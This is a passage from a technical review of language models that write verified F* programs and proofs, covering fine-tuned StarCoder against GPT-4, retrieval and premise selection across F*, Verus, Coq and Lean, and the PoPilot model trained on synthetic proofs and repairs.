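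### Two accepted answers

The group describes two problems that fine-tuned StarCoder solved. The first is `where`, a function in the standard library's module for ordered sets. It takes a set `s` and a condition `c` and returns the set of elements of `s` that satisfy `c`. Given {1, 2, 3, 4} and the condition "is even", it returns {2, 4}.

The goal type is a dependent type that places three requirements on the result. First, the result, viewed as a list, must equal what the standard library's `filter` function returns for the elements of `s`. This requirement alone determines the answer. Second, the result must contain exactly the values in `s` that satisfy `c`. Third, if `s` and the result are both nonempty, the first element of `s` must not come after the first element of the result.

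StarCoder's answer has the following form, here with more readable variable names:

```
match s with
| [] -> empty
| first :: rest ->
  let kept = where rest c in
  if c first then insert' first kept else kept
```

If the set is empty, so is the result. Otherwise the function filters the elements after the first and inserts the first if it satisfies the condition. To write this, a model has to know that the library stores an ordered set as an ordered list, which it could learn from the file context.

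This is an ordinary functional program, with no assertions or lemma calls. F* and Z3 supply the whole proof, and the third clause of the type appears to make it easier. If `first` satisfies the condition, the result must be `first` followed by `kept`, so Z3 must establish that `insert'` puts `first` at the front. Since `s` is in order, `first` comes before the first element of `rest`. The third clause, applied to the recursive call, guarantees that the first element of `rest` does not come after the first element of `kept`. Together, these facts imply that `first` comes before everything in `kept`. Whoever wrote the specification had therefore already included a fact that the recursion needs, and StarCoder only had to write the program.

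The second problem, from the cross-project test, is the lemma that identifies a QUIC "retry" packet by three bits in its header. StarCoder's proof first calls `serialize_header_eq`, an existing lemma about how a header turns into bytes. It then constructs the first byte, using `first_byte_of_header` to collect the information that belongs there and `synth_bitsum'_recip` to pack it into a single number, `x`. Finally, it calls the lemma `serialize_u8_spec` so that Z3 can connect `x` to the byte that represents it in the message.

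Two assertions complete the proof. The first is that the message's first byte equals `x`, and the second is the statement about the three bits. Z3 can prove each from what comes before it.

StarCoder adapted this sequence of steps from a similar proof in the file context, and one of the related examples came from EverParse. The fine-tuning data included nothing from the QUIC project, but the prompt included some of the project's code, as it did for every cross-project problem. The cross-project test therefore measures how well a model can use unfamiliar code in its prompt. This example is weak evidence that StarCoder could prove a lemma unlike any it had seen. But Chakraborty and colleagues point out that proofs about programs contain many similar parts that are tedious to write, and the example is good evidence that the model could save a programmer some of that work. An adapted proof is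 no less certain than an original one, since F* checks both in the same way.

### Small fine-tuned models against GPT-4

The group's main finding is that small fine-tuned models "compare favorably" with large models such as GPT-4 while using much less computation. They report that StarCoder outperformed GPT-4 by up to 21%, which is a relative difference. On the intra-project test, StarCoder scored 43.98% and GPT-4 scored 36.38%, a gap of 7.6 percentage points, or about 450 of the 5,965 problems. On the cross-project test, StarCoder led by 4.4 points, a relative difference of 15%. StarCoder was the only small model to beat GPT-4. Phi-2 and Orca-2 performed about as well as GPT-3.5.

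GPT-4's training data probably included some of the test repositories. If so, its score is too high, and StarCoder's lead would be larger on problems that were new to both models. There is a little evidence against simple memorisation. The group compared each accepted answer with the original definition by counting the tokens one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the answer into the original, relative to the original's length. The answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were further from the originals than those from the fine-tuned models, whereas memorised answers should have been closer. But GPT-4 may still have learned useful facts about these projects, such as the names of their lemmas.

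The fine-tuned models had a different possible advantage because the intra-project test contains 343 renamed copies of training definitions. If StarCoder solved all of them by copying and GPT-4 solved none, the copies would account for 5.8 points of StarCoder's 7.6-point lead. The true effect is probably much smaller, because the search for related examples can usually find these copies and all the models received the same kind of prompt, so GPT-4 could copy them too. The cross-project test contains 7 copies, which could explain at most 0.4 points of StarCoder's 4.4-point lead there, so its lead on unfamiliar projects doesn't depend on copying.

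Fine-tuning also gave the small models some ability that carried over to those projects. GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 solved 451 cross-project problems that none of the small models solved before fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, at least one small model solved 314 of them. The fine-tuned models also solved 165 problems that neither GPT model could. These results suggest that the small models learned more than the habits of the six training projects.

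The experiment compares small models fine-tuned on the training set, such as StarCoder, with the much larger GPT-4, which had only the prompt and whatever F* it had learned before. We therefore can't tell from the results how well a fine-tuned GPT-4 would have done. The comparison was still fair for someone choosing a tool in 2024, because a research group could fine-tune and run StarCoder itself. The fine-tuned StarCoder also stayed the same, whereas OpenAI regularly updated its models, which made the GPT results difficult or impossible to reproduce exactly.

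The 2,048-token limit is a more serious objection to the claim that small models match large ones. It applied equally to all the models, but it probably hurt GPT-4 more. StarCoder had already learned many of the projects' conventions during fine-tuning, whereas GPT-4 relied more on the prompt for them and could have read a much longer one. When the group gave GPT-4 a higher limit on a random sample of 100 problems, GPT-4 overtook StarCoder.

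## What retrieving related definitions contributes

GPT-4 overtook the fine-tuned StarCoder once its prompt could hold more of the surrounding code. A verified project is far too large for a 2,048-token prompt, so a program has to search the project and choose what to include. Chakraborty and colleagues used this step, called retrieval, to supply part of every prompt in their experiments.

Besides the goal type, each prompt contained file context, related examples and selected premises. The file context was the modules that the file opens and the definitions above the goal. When these definitions did not all fit, the group kept the ones nearest the goal. Related examples were definitions from other files whose types resembled the goal type. The prompt included them in full, so the model could imitate how they were written. Selected premises were definitions that the answer was likely to use,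 such as a lemma that the proof has to call, and the prompt included only their short names. The group also tried including more information about each premise, but the results got worse, probably because fewer premises then fitted into the 300 tokens available.

### Similar types and useful lemmas

To find related examples, the group used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers). Texts with similar content should get vectors that point in similar directions. The cosine similarity of two vectors a and b measures this:

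cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding entries, and ‖a‖ is the length of a. Suppose the goal type has the vector (3, 4) and two candidates have the vectors (4, 3) and (4, −3). All three vectors have length 5. The first candidate scores (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 and the second scores (12 − 12)/25 = 0, so the first goes into the prompt. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

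The group assumed that definitions with similar types are often similar themselves. For example, the lemma `append_count` is about counting a value in two joined lists. A lemma that the length of two joined lists is the sum of their lengths has a similar type, and its proof has the same two cases and the same recursive call, so a model given one can easily write the other.

But the lemma a proof needs may not resemble the goal. Suppose that the goal is to prove that reversing a list does not change how often a value occurs in it:

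```
count v (reverse xs) = count v xs
```

If `reverse` appends the first element to the end of the reversed remainder, the proof needs `append_count`. The goal type does not mention `append`, so a search for similar types might rank `append_count` below many lemmas about `reverse` that don't help.

### Training the premise selector

The corpus records which definitions each human author used, so the group could train a model to select premises. They fine-tuned `all-MiniLM-L6-v2`, an embedding model with 22 million parameters. Nobody knows which related examples would have helped, so the group had no equivalent data for training a model to find examples, and they used OpenAI's much larger `text-embedding-ada-002` unchanged.

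For a training definition g, the true premises p₁, …, pₙ are the definitions whose names occur in the body of g but not in its type. The group also drew n false premises q₁, …, qₙ at random from the other definitions in scope, leaving out any whose name occurs in g. If e(x) is the embedding of x, the loss is

(1/2n) Σᵢ [ (e(g) · e(qᵢ))² + (e(g) · e(pᵢ) − 1)² ]

The loss is smallest when the product is 1 for every true premise and 0 for every false one. Suppose that g is the lemma about `reverse`, its one true premise is `append_count`, and the false premise is a lemma about machine integers. If the products are 0.6 for `append_count` and 0.3 for the other lemma, the loss is

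½ (0.3² + (0.6 − 1)²) = ½ (0.09 + 0.16) = 0.125

If training changes the products to 0.9 and 0.1, the loss falls to ½ (0.01 + 0.01) = 0.01. For a new goal, the selector ranks the available definitions by cosine similarity, and the prompt lists as many names as fit.

This example also suggests a weakness in the training. A false premise drawn at random will often come from an unrelated library, so the selector can reject it without learning much. Choosing among twenty lemmas about lists is harder, and random draws give the selector less practice at it.

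### Leaving out one kind of information

To measure what each kind contributes, Chakraborty and colleagues removed one kind at a time and fine-tuned Phi-2 again with the shorter prompts. They chose Phi-2 because it took the least compute to train. In another run, they replaced the selector's list with the true premises. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with ten attempts.

| Prompt | Intra-project | Cross-project |
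|---|---|---|
| Full prompt | 31.10 | 20.97 |
| No file context | 21.89 | 10.97 |
| No related examples | 25.92 | 21.82 |
| No selected premises | 31.15 | 20.35 |
| True premises supplied | 35.84 | 23.74 |

The file context matters most. Removing it lowers Phi-2's score by a relative 29.6% on the intra-project test and 47.7% on the cross-project test, which uses unfamiliar projects. The larger drop there makes sense, because the file context is the only part of the prompt that shows code from those projects. The paper's summary of these results gives the loss as "up to 29.6%", which is true only of the intra-project test.

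Related examples add 5.2 percentage points on the intra-project test. On the cross-project test, the score is slightly higher without them, but the difference is about 15 problems and may be due to chance. Chakraborty and colleagues conclude that examples help most when they come from the same project, which was impossible on the cross-project test because all the examples came from the training set.

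Even the intra-project gain may partly reflect copying. The gain is about 309 problems, fewer than the 343 renamed copies of training definitions in the test. Phi-2 must have solved some of these copies without the examples, since it was also fine-tuned on the original definitions, so the copies probably don't explain the whole gain. A run without the copies would show how much examples help on new problems, but the group did not report one.

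How the prompt presents this information also matters. The group normally introduced each part with a short description in English. Marking the parts with tags instead worked almost as well, scoring 30.76% on the intra-project test. With only a separator between parts, the score fell to 10.54%, lower than in any run that omitted one part. The group suggests that Phi-2 could no longer distinguish the parts.

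### Why the selector did not help

Removing the selected premises changed the scores by less than one percentage point on both tests. This surprised the researchers, because LeanDojo had reported that premise selection improves proofs in Lean.

Part of the explanation is that the selector ranked premises poorly. The group measured this with mean average precision. For each true premise, this metric takes the share of candidates ranked at or above it that are true premises, and then averages these shares. If a proof uses two premises and the selector ranks them first and fourth, the shares are 1/1 and 2/4, which average 0.75. The final score is the mean over all problems, and a perfect selector scores 1.

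| Selector | Intra-project | Cross-project |
|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, before fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.16 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2, after fine-tuning | 0.32 | 0.18 |
| Pythia 160M, before fine-tuning | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Pythia 160M, after fine-tuning | 0.34 | 0.13 |
| OpenAI's model, not fine-tuned | 0.19 | 0.19 |

Fine-tuning the selectors doubled their scores on projects in the training data but barely changed them on other projects, where OpenAI's general-purpose model did slightly better without any training on F*. The selectors seem to have learned which lemmas go together in the training projects rather than how to recognise a useful lemma in a new one.

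This can't be the whole explanation, because the selector's better ranking did not help Phi-2 on familiar projects either. Phi-2 had been trained on the same files and may already have learned which lemmas go with which goals. It may also have learned during fine-tuning to treat most names in the list as irrelevant.

A short list of names can help if the names are right. With the true premises, Phi-2's success rate rose by 4.7 percentage points on the intra-project test (about 280 more problems solved) and by 2.8 points on the cross-project test (about 50 more). Attempts that failed because F* could not find a name fell by about a quarter, from 30,108 to 22,149.

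We shouldn't expect any selector to match these scores, because the true premises reveal part of the answer. If the list contains a single lemma, the proof is probably little more than a call to that lemma. Even with this help, Phi-2 failed on 64% of the intra-project problems and still made up thousands of names. It also needed the premises' statements and a way to combine them, which the names alone don't provide.

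Chakraborty and colleagues also compared the names in each original definition with the names in the three parts of the prompt. The overlap was higher for problems that the models solved, by 0.84 standard deviations for related examples, 0.34 for the file context and 0.28 for selected premises. The runs in which the group removed part of the prompt are better evidence of what each part contributes. A large overlap with a related example often means that the training set contains a very similar definition, and such problems may be easy for other reasons too. The larger difference for related examples therefore does not necessarily contradict the finding that the file context matters most.

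### Longer prompts

All of these results depend on the short prompt. In its test of longer prompts, the group gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a limit of 16,000 tokens on the sample of 100 problems. The file context could now take up 10,000 tokens instead of 500, related examples 3,000 instead of 400, and premises 2,000 instead of 300. With ten attempts at each problem, the models solved the following numbers:

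| Model | 2,048 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 29 | 35 |
| GPT-4 | 37 | 50 |
| StarCoder, fine-tuned | 45 | not tested |

GPT-4's lead of five problems over StarCoder could easily be chance in a sample of this size. GPT-4's improvement of 13 problems is better evidence, because it comes from the same model on the same problems. Most of the extra space went to the file context, which fits the earlier finding that Phi-2 depended on it most. But the group enlarged every part of the prompt and also raised the limit on the answer from 500 to 1,000 tokens, so some of the newly solved problems may have needed only longer answers. The group considered a run on all the problems too expensive.

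Longer prompts make a selector that only supplies names less useful. If a prompt can hold the whole file and the files it depends on, the model can read the lemmas themselves. Retrieval is still necessary when a project is too large to fit in the prompt.

### The higher scores on version 2

For version 2 of the corpus, Chakraborty and colleagues changed the search for related examples so that it could use any file that does not depend on the file containing the goal, including files from the same test project. This rule still excludes any file that uses the goal definition, and it is closer to a programmer's situation, since someone adding a lemma to a project can read the rest of it.

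The group did not retrain the models. StarCoder's score with ten attempts rose from 43.98% to 56.07% on the intra-project test and from 32.90% to 58.13% on the cross-project test. Phi-2 and GPT-3.5 also roughly doubled their cross-project scores, to 40.59% and 41.63%. The group had no complete results for GPT-4.

It would be wrong to credit the new search with the whole increase, because the test problems changed as well. Far more of the cross-project problems are simply typed in version 2, and definitions are shorter on both tests. Their average length fell from 124 tokens to 46 on the intra-project test and from 60 to 30 on the cross-project test. The scores by class show how much the mix of problems matters. These are StarCoder's:

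| Class | V1, intra-project | V1, cross-project | V2, intra-project | V2, cross-project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simply typed | 61.46 | 50.34 | 73.05 | 73.36 |
| Dependently typed | 41.21 | 32.01 | 49.94 | 49.58 |
| Proofs | 35.74 | 25.93 | 46.41 | 39.06 |
| All | 43.98 | 32.90 | 56.07 | 58.13 |

If the version 2 cross-project test had the same mix of classes as version 1, StarCoder would score

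0.084 × 73.36 + 0.809 × 49.58 + 0.107 × 39.06 ≈ 50.5%

The different mix therefore accounts for about 8 of the 25 points that StarCoder gained on this test. On the intra-project test, the same calculation gives 53.8%, so the mix accounts for about 2 of the 12 points gained there.

The remaining increases of about 18 and 10 points could come from better examples, shorter definitions or the different projects in the test. The published figures do not separate these causes. Separating them would require running the old and new searches on the same problems.

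Some indirect evidence suggests that the new search helped. In version 1, StarCoder did 9 to 11 points worse on unfamiliar projects in every class. In version 2, this gap disappeared for simply typed and dependently typed definitions, as one would expect if the model was now given examples from the same project. A gap of 7 points remained for proofs.

The group says that the difference between the two tests is no longer significant and attributes the higher cross-project score to that test's larger share of simply typed problems. The explanation is sound, because if the cross-project test had the same mix of problems as the intra-project test, StarCoder would score 54.3% on it, slightly less than its 56.07% on the intra-project test. But a gap between the tests remains for proofs, which is not visible in the overall scores.

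### Retrieval in Verus

Verus is a verifier for Rust programs. Like F*, it relies on Z3, and programmers have to add assertions and lemma calls when Z3 fails. Researchers working on Verus have also tested retrieval on whole projects, but their models receive the finished program and its specification and write only the proof.

*RAGVERUS* (Zhong, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) first tested retrieval on 139 short, self-contained programs. GPT-4o solved 25 of them in five attempts with a fixed set of examples, and 84 with examples chosen for each problem by code similarity. These programs do not depend on a larger project, so the improvement came entirely from better examples. Much of it probably came from examples of correct Verus syntax, which GPT-4o often got wrong.

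The results were different on VeriSMo, a verified security module for virtual machines. GPT-4o could revise its answers after Verus reported errors, and retrieval raised the number of problems it solved from 59 to 75 out of 383, a 27% increase. All 16 additional problems were among the 52 whose original proofs call no other proof functions. On the other 331 problems, GPT-4o solved 52 both with and without retrieval.

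*Towards Repository-Level Program Verification with Large Language Models* (Zhong and Si, 2025) extended the test to four projects with 755 problems. On the three new projects, retrieval also helped with the harder problems, raising the number solved from 42 to 67, so it can help with proofs that need other lemmas, even though it did not on VeriSMo. Across all four projects, GPT-4o solved 153 problems with retrieval and 111 without it.

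Zhong and Si also varied the retrieved material on the 129 problems from one project, IronKV:

| Material in the prompt | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No retrieval | 21 |
| Full retrieval | 27 |
| Random material | 18 |
| Material from IronKV only | 16 |
| True premises in place of retrieved ones | 22 |

Restricting the search to the project itself made the Verus results worse, which seems to conflict with the F* results, where examples seemed to help most when they came from the same project. GPT-4o had not been fine-tuned on Verus, so it may have relied on a wide range of examples to learn the language, while Phi-2 had already learned F* from the training set.

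The true premises also did worse than the retrieved ones. Zhong and Si think a list of function signatures gave GPT-4o too little information about types and how to use the functions. Phi-2 was given only names and still benefited, perhaps because fine-tuning had taught it to use them. But a difference of five problems out of 129 may also be due to chance.

*KVerus* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a later system, handles definitions and lemmas separately. It builds a graph that links each function to the types, specifications and other functions it refers to. Starting from the function to be verified, it follows these links for up to three steps and adds what it finds to the prompt. This supplies the definitions needed to understand the goal, even if they are in other files.

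The graph cannot find a lemma that the unfinished proof doesn't yet mention. To find such lemmas, KVerus has a language model describe each undocumented lemma in ordinary English. The model then summarises what the new proof requires, and the system searches for lemmas whose descriptions match. KVerus solved 51.0% of the problems in three sets from larger projects, compared with 4.5% for a model that could retry several times but lacked such a system. Liu and colleagues also gave KVerus up-to-date documentation and a procedure for repairing errors, so retrieval accounts for only part of this difference.

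### Examples and premises in Coq and Lean

The best evidence on how examples compare with premises comes from Coq. *Rango (2024)* describes a system that retrieves earlier proofs (examples) and lemmas (premises) from the project for a fine-tuned model, which writes the Coq proof one step at a time. On a sample of 500 theorems, the system proved 150 with both, 145 without the lemmas, 102 without the earlier proofs and 93 without either. This matches the F* results on familiar projects, where examples helped and selected premises did not.

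Another version of the system was given only the lines just above the theorem, much like the file context in F*. It proved 3,259 of 10,396 theorems, compared with 3,325 for the version that searched the whole project. Alternating between the two raised the total to 3,478. Much of what a proof needs is evidently near the theorem, but a search can find useful material elsewhere.

*Rango* also supports the idea that fine-tuning and retrieval supply some of the same information. When the training set included other files from the test projects, the version without retrieval proved 127 of 500 theorems, up from 89. The version with retrieval improved less, from 160 to 184, because retrieval already supplied some of what the additional training taught. This may be why a better selector did not help Phi-2 on projects it had been trained on.

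Rango's results depended heavily on its search method. It finds similar proofs with BM-25, a formula that compares the words in two texts and gives more weight to rare ones. When it used embeddings from the neural network CodeBERT instead, it proved only 2,283 theorems. In verified code, a rare name that occurs in two goals may be a better sign of a useful example than general similarity. Chakraborty and colleagues did not test a word-based search for F*.

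Selectors for Lean also perform poorly on unfamiliar problems. *DAPS (2026)* reports that earlier selectors found over 60% of the true premises among their first 16 suggestions for theorems from Lean's main mathematical library, but less than 3% for problems in the style of mathematics competitions. A new selector that also learns from the links between theorems found 13.84% for the competition-style problems, which is a large improvement but still misses most of the lemmas a proof needs.

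One way around the problem is to search for lemmas that match the planned steps of the proof. *On Reasoning-Centric LLM-based Automated Theorem Proving (2026)* describes a system in which a language model first writes a proof plan in ordinary language. The system then compares each step with descriptions of the available lemmas. In the list-reversal example, the plan might include the step "split the count for the joined list into two counts", which resembles `append_count` even though the goal does not mention joining lists.

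A coding agent can also look for material itself. In the workflow in *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny (2026)*, the agent has instructions to consult related proofs and libraries before it starts a proof. It can also read notes from earlier work, including notes on failed approaches. A corpus of finished definitions such as FStarDataSet does not include failed approaches.

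## PoPilot: training on synthetic proofs and repairs

Finished software contains hardly any failed proofs, so a model trained on it has little chance to learn how to fix one. Zhang and colleagues used language models to produce thousands of new F* problems, along with failed definitions paired with corrected versions, and trained a model on the result. Their model, PoPilot, dates from February 2025 and has 14 billion parameters. It can write a definition for a given goal type and try to repair a definition that F* has rejected.

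The group's premise is that there is too little F* code for ordinary training. F* makes up less than 0.002% of the files in The Stack v2, while Java makes up about 8%. General-purpose models therefore learn little F* in pretraining, and little is available for fine-tuning. The shortage is worst for large projects, where a proof depends on lemmas and types from elsewhere in the repository.

### The training data

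PoPilot is a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, an openly available model for code. Its training mixture had about 300,000 examples:

| Material | Examples | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Existing definitions | 30,000 | People wrote them for verified F* projects |
| New definitions in the same projects | 30,000 | Language models wrote them and F* accepted them |
| Repairs of mutated definitions | 30,000 | A program damaged correct definitions |
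| Repairs of real failures | 30,000 | Language models failed to solve a problem |
| Small F* problems, other code and Lean proofs | 180,000 | Language models and existing datasets |

Only a tenth of the mixture is F* code that people wrote for real software. These existing definitions come from the corpus that Chakraborty and colleagues mined.

To make the small problems, the group showed snippets of F* and OCaml code to five open models and asked them for programming tasks inspired by the snippets, with solutions. Some tasks describe a program in English, and others require a proof about given code. Each solution had to be self-contained so that F* could check it without loading a project.

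For the new definitions, the group gave two models the opened modules, some premises, and example definitions from a real project. The models had to invent a different type and write a definition of that type. The group then removed near-copies of existing definitions and anything that overlapped with the test problems.

Each repair example contains a goal type, an incorrect definition and F*'s error message, and the model has to produce a correct definition. To generate some of these examples, the group wrote a program that randomly changes correct definitions, for instance by deleting a branch or replacing an argument with an underscore. If the program deleted the recursive call from `append_count`, F* would reject the lemma because Z3 does not do induction, and the model would have to put the call back.

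The other repair examples start from mistakes that language models made. The group had models attempt both the existing and the newly generated problems and kept the failures. For each failure, the correct answer was either the existing definition or a model's repair that F* accepted.

One repair problem in the paper comes from miTLS-F*. The goal type has the form `LL.clens a b`, which describes a way to get a value of type `b` from a value of type `a`. The failed solution gives its type as `LL.clens b`, leaving out `a`. F* reports that `LL.clens b` is not a complete type and that the solution's body has type `LL.clens a b`. The error message therefore contains the correct type, and a model that has learned to use such messages only has to copy it.

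The group added code in other languages because earlier research found that varied training tasks help a model generalise. These additions include general programming exercises, bug fixes in common languages, and 20,000 examples of proofs in Lean.

### What the checker filters out

F* makes it easy to filter generated data. Zhang and colleagues ran F* on every generated solution, whereas in most programming languages someone has to write tests for each solution or have another model judge it, and either method can miss errors. Filtering was important because the models that generated the data were bad at F* and got many solutions wrong. The rejected solutions were useful too, since each came with an error message and could become a repair problem.

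But F* cannot tell whether a problem is worth training on. One of the group's small problems concerns a function `list_with_length`, which takes a list of integers and returns it together with its length. The task, in English, is to prove that the returned list is as long as the original. The accepted answer is a lemma with the following conclusion, slightly shortened here:

```
snd (list_with_length xs) = length xs
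```

Here `snd` selects the second part of the result, the number. The lemma therefore states that the returned number equals the length of the original list, and it does not mention the returned list. F* accepted the answer because it checks a proof only against the formal statement, not the English. The proof only asserts the statement again, so Z3 must have proved it without help. Chakraborty and colleagues removed lemmas of this kind from their corpus.

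The new definitions inside real projects have a similar weakness. A model that writes both the type and the definition can produce an easy type, whereas engineers wrote the original types to meet the software's needs. Checking the results further favours easy problems, because a long proof has more places to go wrong. The group found that its method produced many short definitions but struggled with longer ones, and it views this favourably because short definitions are also the most common kind in real projects. The paper does not mention any filter for escape hatches such as `admit()` in the generated code.

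Work on Dafny, another verification language, suggests that additional filtering is worthwhile. *ATLAS* (2025) describes a synthetic Dafny dataset built with checks for soundness and completeness. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on this dataset solved 65.8% of 178 test tasks within five attempts, compared with 58.4% when trained on data produced without these checks. The difference is about 13 tasks, so chance may explain part of it.

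Generated programs can also be correct but too similar. VeruSyn, a much larger dataset for the Rust verifier Verus, contains 6.9 million verified programs, according to *Fine-Tuning Qwen3-27B for C-to-Rust Code Translation* (2026). Programs that a model invents freely rarely use some features that real systems need, such as reasoning about individual bits. For VeruSyn, experts therefore also wrote a starting program for each topic in the Verus tutorial, and the model produced thousands of variants. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that these two methods raised the number of topics covered from 4 to 12. PoPilot's small problems started from F* and OCaml snippets the group had collected, without a comparable list of topics to cover.

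### The 64% margin

The main test had 1,000 problems from real F* projects, held out from training. The prompts contained the same kinds of information as those used by Chakraborty and colleagues but could be up to 4,096 tokens long, twice the earlier limit.

The group tested each model in two ways, both allowing ten attempts per problem. In one run, the model generated all ten definitions independently. In the other, it generated five, and if all five failed, the group picked one failure at random and gave the model five chances to repair it using the error message. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

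| Model | Five samples, then five repairs | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 23.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.3 | 28.6 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 26.9 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, before fine-tuning | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| PoPilot | 39.4 | 38.5 |

The paper's title claims that PoPilot is "64% better than GPT-4o". This figure comes from the run with repairs:

(39.4 − 23.9) / 23.9 ≈ 0.648

The margin is relative. PoPilot solved 155 more of the 1,000 problems, a difference of 15.5 percentage points, and still failed on about 60% of the 1,000.

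GPT-4o was also not the strongest competitor. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, PoPilot's base model, did slightly better than GPT-4o before any training on F*. DeepSeek-Coder-33B did better still, and PoPilot's relative margin over it is 46% with repairs and 34% with ten samples. These are large improvements for a model less than half its size, but they are smaller than the margin over GPT-4o in the paper's title.

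The ten models compared with PoPilot ranged from 7 billion parameters to hundreds of billions, but all solved between 18.7% and 24.4% of the problems with five samples. Perhaps about a fifth of the problems are easy for any competent model, for example because the prompt includes a very similar definition, and the rest need knowledge of F* that none of these models had.

We can't compare PoPilot's 39.4% with the 43.98% that the fine-tuned StarCoder achieved on the first benchmark. The prompts and test problems were different, and Zhang and colleagues do not report how many of their 1,000 problems come from projects that also supplied training data.

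### What each kind of data adds

The best comparison for judging the synthetic data is the same 14-billion-parameter model trained only on existing definitions, which is essentially the earlier fine-tuning method applied to a newer model. The group trained this version and several others, adding one kind of data at a time:

| Training data | Five samples | Gain from five repairs | Total | Ten samples |
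|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0 | 0.4 | 24.4 | 26.9 |
| Existing definitions | 30.7 | 1.0 | 31.7 | 35.3 |
| Existing and new definitions | 32.2 | 2.2 | 34.4 | 36.2 |
| The same, plus mutation repairs | 32.7 | 0.7 | 33.4 | 37.5 |
| The same, plus real-failure repairs instead | 33.1 | 4.2 | 37.3 | 37.2 |
| The same, plus both kinds of repair | 34.0 | 4.7 | 38.7 | 38.0 |
| PoPilot (everything) | 33.0 | 6.4 | 39.4 | 38.5 |

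With ten samples, training on existing definitions raised the score by 8.4 points, and all the synthetic and additional data together raised it by another 3.2. Most of the improvement in writing definitions therefore came from human-written code. The additional data helped more in the run with repairs, where it added 7.7 points, compared with 7.3 from existing definitions.

The repair examples from real failures were the most useful addition. With them, the gain from repairs rose from 2.2 to 4.2 points, whereas with the mutation examples it fell to 0.7. Both sets contained 30,000 examples, so the amount of training can't explain the difference. The group concludes that random mutations do not resemble the mistakes that models make.

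The details of the mutations support this explanation. The models' most common errors were names that F* could not find and incorrect syntax. The mutation program deliberately left names unchanged, and its output would rarely contain a syntax error because it worked on the structure of definitions that F* had already parsed. The examples therefore gave the model little practice with the errors it was most likely to make. Using both kinds of repair together gave the better total, 38.7% compared with 37.3%, but a difference of 14 problems out of 1,000 could be chance.

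The 180,000 small problems and other examples added only 0.7 points to the total at the last step, but they helped a smaller model much more. When the group fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder on existing definitions alone, its score with repairs fell from 23.6% to 16.5%. Adding new definitions and repairs raised it to 19.7%, and only the full mixture raised it above its starting point, to 25.8%. The paper does not explain the initial fall. Chakraborty and colleagues had seen small models improve greatly after fine-tuning on F*, but those models could solve almost nothing beforehand, so their scores had less room to fall.

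### Repair or another sample

For the models in this test, starting again worked about as well as fixing the error in a failed attempt. PoPilot solved 394 problems with five samples and five repairs, and 385 with ten samples. Of the ten models compared, six did better with ten samples, three did better with repairs, and one did equally well with both. DeepSeek-V3 scored 6.3 points lower with repairs than with ten samples.

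Repair has a disadvantage in this comparison, because all five repairs start from one failed attempt, which may not be fixable. The group also tried repairing each of the five failures once, but for the model trained with both kinds of repair data, this reduced the gain from 4.7 points to 1.7. The group suggests that repair is hard and that a model needs several tries at it. However, the model had five tries at each problem either way, so this does not explain why it did better when all five started from the same failure.

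The group also used that model to repair failures by other models. Each of the others made five attempts, and the trained model then had five chances to repair one of the failures:

| Model that made the first five attempts | With its own repairs | With the trained model's repairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 23.9 | 36.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 26.4 | 35.0 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 26.9 | 32.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 23.5 | 28.3 |

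This is a 54% relative improvement for GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small specialised model could serve as a debugging assistant for larger ones.

The trained model solved more problems alone than any of the pairs did, reaching 38.7% with five samples and five repairs of its own. It may also have solved some problems in the table by ignoring the failed definition and writing a new one, since the repair prompt includes the goal type and related examples. The paper does not compare these repairs with five fresh samples from the trained model on the same problems, so it does not establish whether GPT-4o's failures were useful.

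### The test on small problems

PoPilot's training data also helped with small, self-contained F* problems. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these problems and other code solved 74% of them on the first attempt, compared with 50% before training and 60% for GPT-4o. After one repair, it reached 77%, slightly behind DeepSeek-V3 at 78%.

These scores are weaker evidence of skill at F* programming than the project-level results. The 2,000 test problems are a sample of the group's own synthetic data, so the model was trained on problems from the same generators in the same format. When a task is in English, the model also writes its own types, and F* can only check the code against those. An answer with a weak type may therefore pass without solving the task.

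Training on the other programming languages helped more on the same test than it did in real projects. Adding the other code and Lean proofs to 93,000 F* problems raised a 7-billion-parameter model's first-attempt score from 48% to 58%.

### Newer models and later training

The models in the comparison are now old, and the group tested them with short prompts and at most one round of repair. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a chapter of the F* manual, describes a change in late 2025, when models such as Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 became available inside coding agents. It reports that agents can now write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs, including in F* and Pulse. PoPilot's lead over GPT-4o therefore does not show whether a specialised model would beat a current general one.

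Later training efforts have used reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, the verifier checks the attempt, and training makes accepted attempts more likely. Any accepted proof earns the reward, whereas ordinary fine-tuning teaches the model to reproduce one answer. Swamy (2026) recalls in *Formalizing Data Structures and Algorithms with Agents* that Microsoft researchers tried this on more than a million lines of F* and Pulse and saw improvements, but set the work aside because the models were still too weak.

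For Dafny, *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compares a 35-billion-parameter model trained in this way with two general-purpose models on held-out problems from DafnyBench, a collection of Dafny programs:

| Model | Writing code | Repairing proof annotations |
|---|---|---|
| Trained 35B model | 93.5 | 76.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.7 | 90.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 97.6 | 95.4 |

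The trained model matched the larger systems at writing code but was 14 to 19 points behind at repairing annotations, the assertions and loop invariants that help the verifier find a proof. The additional data had helped PoPilot most with repair, but its competitors in early 2025 could hardly repair F* at all.

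## How experts write F* proofs, and an agent modelled on them

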